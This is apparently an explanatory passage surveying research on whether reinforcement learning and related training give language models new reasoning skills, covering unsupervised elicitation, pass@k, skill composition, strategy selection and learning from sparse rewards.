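The model learned from outside information. A program compared every solution with a reference answer, and the model earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's. At 128 solutions per step for 1,000 steps, it could have received 128,000 of these outside labels. The procedure also discarded any question that the model had answered wrongly every time, since these were usually beyond its ability, so the model trained only on problems it could already sometimes solve.

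### Training on consistent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the answer key. Their method looks for a set of labels that makes sense to the model as a whole, then trains the model on them. It scores each set like this:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow one idea. They would also be easy to predict if every label were "true", so the second term penalises contradictions, such as calling two solutions correct when they end in different answers. The constant α balances the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and mostly keeps changes that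 raise the score.

Training on the model's own labels matched training on the true labels for two tasks, judging maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. On a third, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it beat training on labels from human crowdworkers. The pretrained models often did no better than guessing when asked directly, so these results are good evidence of hidden competence. The training brought it out, much as sharpening brings out answers that a model already rates highly.

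Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method should fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one containing the word "sun" as better, but they prompted Llama 3.1 70B only to judge which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than chance. The model could surely recognize the word "sun", but it lacked the rule, which one sentence in the prompt could have supplied. A concept that the model had never learned should be at least as hard to recover with this method.

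Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. A model with a coherent set of misconceptions could score well on both terms of the formula. Repeating the process is unlikely to help, since Song and colleagues found that the gains from training on a model's own verdicts stopped within two or three rounds.

### Outside data and rewards

Outside data can supply almost anything that someone can write down. Worked solutions can teach a model a method. Developers often get these solutions from a stronger model, a practice called distillation.

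A reward carries much less information, because it indicates only whether an answer was right. A model could in principle find the raffle number this way, but it would need about 500,000 guesses on average even if it never repeated one. Rewards are more useful for learning procedures, because a method that works on one problem may work on many others, as it did for school maths in the *LUMOS* tests.

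Training a model with rewards from an answer key or a set of tests clearly makes it more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns new methods or only uses more often the methods it already had. Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem:

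pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 5% to 45%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 100 attempts succeeds, the base model would score 99% and the trained one 50%. The training made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it could solve.

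Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

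Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the school maths problems that were hardest for the base model. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. In programming, an answer has to pass every test, which is nearly impossible by luck.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't give a model new ways of reasoning. Distillation did better in their tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed.

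A high pass@k shows that a model can produce correct answers when sampled repeatedly, but not that it can recognise them, because an outside checker identifies the correct ones. A pass@k of zero doesn't prove that a capability is missing, since more attempts or another prompt might succeed. With enough attempts, though, even random text would eventually contain a solution.

An average score such as pass@k can also hide what a model has and hasn't learned. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training taught models to reuse familiar sub-calculations in new arrangements, but the models still struggled when most of the calculation was in the right-hand part of the expression.

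### Learning to combine skills

Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' models had little reason to learn anything new, because the base models could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts. In Yuan and colleagues' own experiment, Llama-3.1-8B first learned each of the 25 invented functions separately. They then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another, and tested it on longer chains made from functions that it had never combined during this training.

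Accuracy on chains of three rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Rewarding the model only for single functions left both near zero. On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Before the training, more than half of the model's errors on chains of three came from ignoring the chain. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

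The skill carried over to Countdown only if the model had already learned the basics of that puzzle. With the basics alone, it solved about 17% of three-number problems. Training on chains of string functions raised this to 35%. A model with the string training but not the basics failed completely.

Ordinary maths problems provide similar evidence. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. Four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters then scored 69–80% on chains of three problems, compared with 40–70% after the same kind of training on single problems. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. This fits Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions and suggests that training has to reward combining skills.

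### Choosing between known strategies

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards.

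One version of the model was taught to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do both. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards version had barely improved (57.0% to 58.3%). The backwards version rose from 24.5% to 50.8%, entirely because it got better at problems that suited its strategy. The version taught both rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly by learning which strategy to use for each problem. None of the versions developed a strategy it hadn't been taught.

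Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning made no progress, even though the model could do each part. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The starting chain length may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, which their model could already solve occasionally, so it had successes to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three to five. Their arithmetic has only 11 possible answers, so a model that couldn't solve a chain would still guess right about one time in 11, and training would then reward the faulty reasoning that came before the guess. Nobody has tested this explanation by starting Krishnamurthy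 and colleagues' model on chains of two.

### New procedures from familiar steps

Yuan and colleagues' model may have already learned from web text how to combine steps. If so, the training only strengthened a skill the model already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model themselves on a puzzle with known rules. Each rule replaces a short string of letters with a single letter, and the model has to reduce a long string to a given letter. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a".

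The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens so that the model could not solve the hardest problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model failed all 32,768 attempts (1,024 on each of 32 problems), which puts its average success rate below about one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that never appeared as single steps in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

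The rewards depended only on the format and the final letter, so an invalid shortcut could also have earned one. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step, and they found that the model relied increasingly on valid shortcuts. Training it to imitate only its successful attempts worked less well. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, which imitation copies, whereas reinforcement learning also discourages steps that are common in failed attempts.

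This is strong evidence that rewards can produce a procedure the model didn't have. It is weaker evidence that they can make an impossible task possible, because the token limit made these problems hard. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. Pretraining also mattered, since models learned the shortcuts well only if they had often seen several replacements in a row during it. Seeing the same number scattered among other steps was not enough.

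The main result held for Qwen3-4B on a task about simplifying logic circuits. On four levels of problems too long to solve step by step, the starting model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at the respective levels within 16 attempts. It also correctly used a simplification that it had never seen demonstrated and that its training had never required.

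### When no attempt succeeds

If every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives a model nothing to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame this with a more informative reward. They created puzzles that had to be solved in a new programming language. On one type of puzzle, Qwen3-4B never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts per problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help.

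The researchers then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests that each program passed. This reward alone soon stopped helping, and almost no program passed every test. But when they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model occasionally succeeded and could learn from those successes. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles of that type.

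Those tests ran the model's wrong programs to find which was closest to working. Self-grading could not easily have replaced them, because the model would have had to judge this in a language it couldn't yet use.

In other programming tasks, such as simulating a bouncing ball, training carried over to harder versions of familiar problems and to some new combinations of skills. It mostly did not carry over to problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a certain starting position makes the ball repeat the same path forever.
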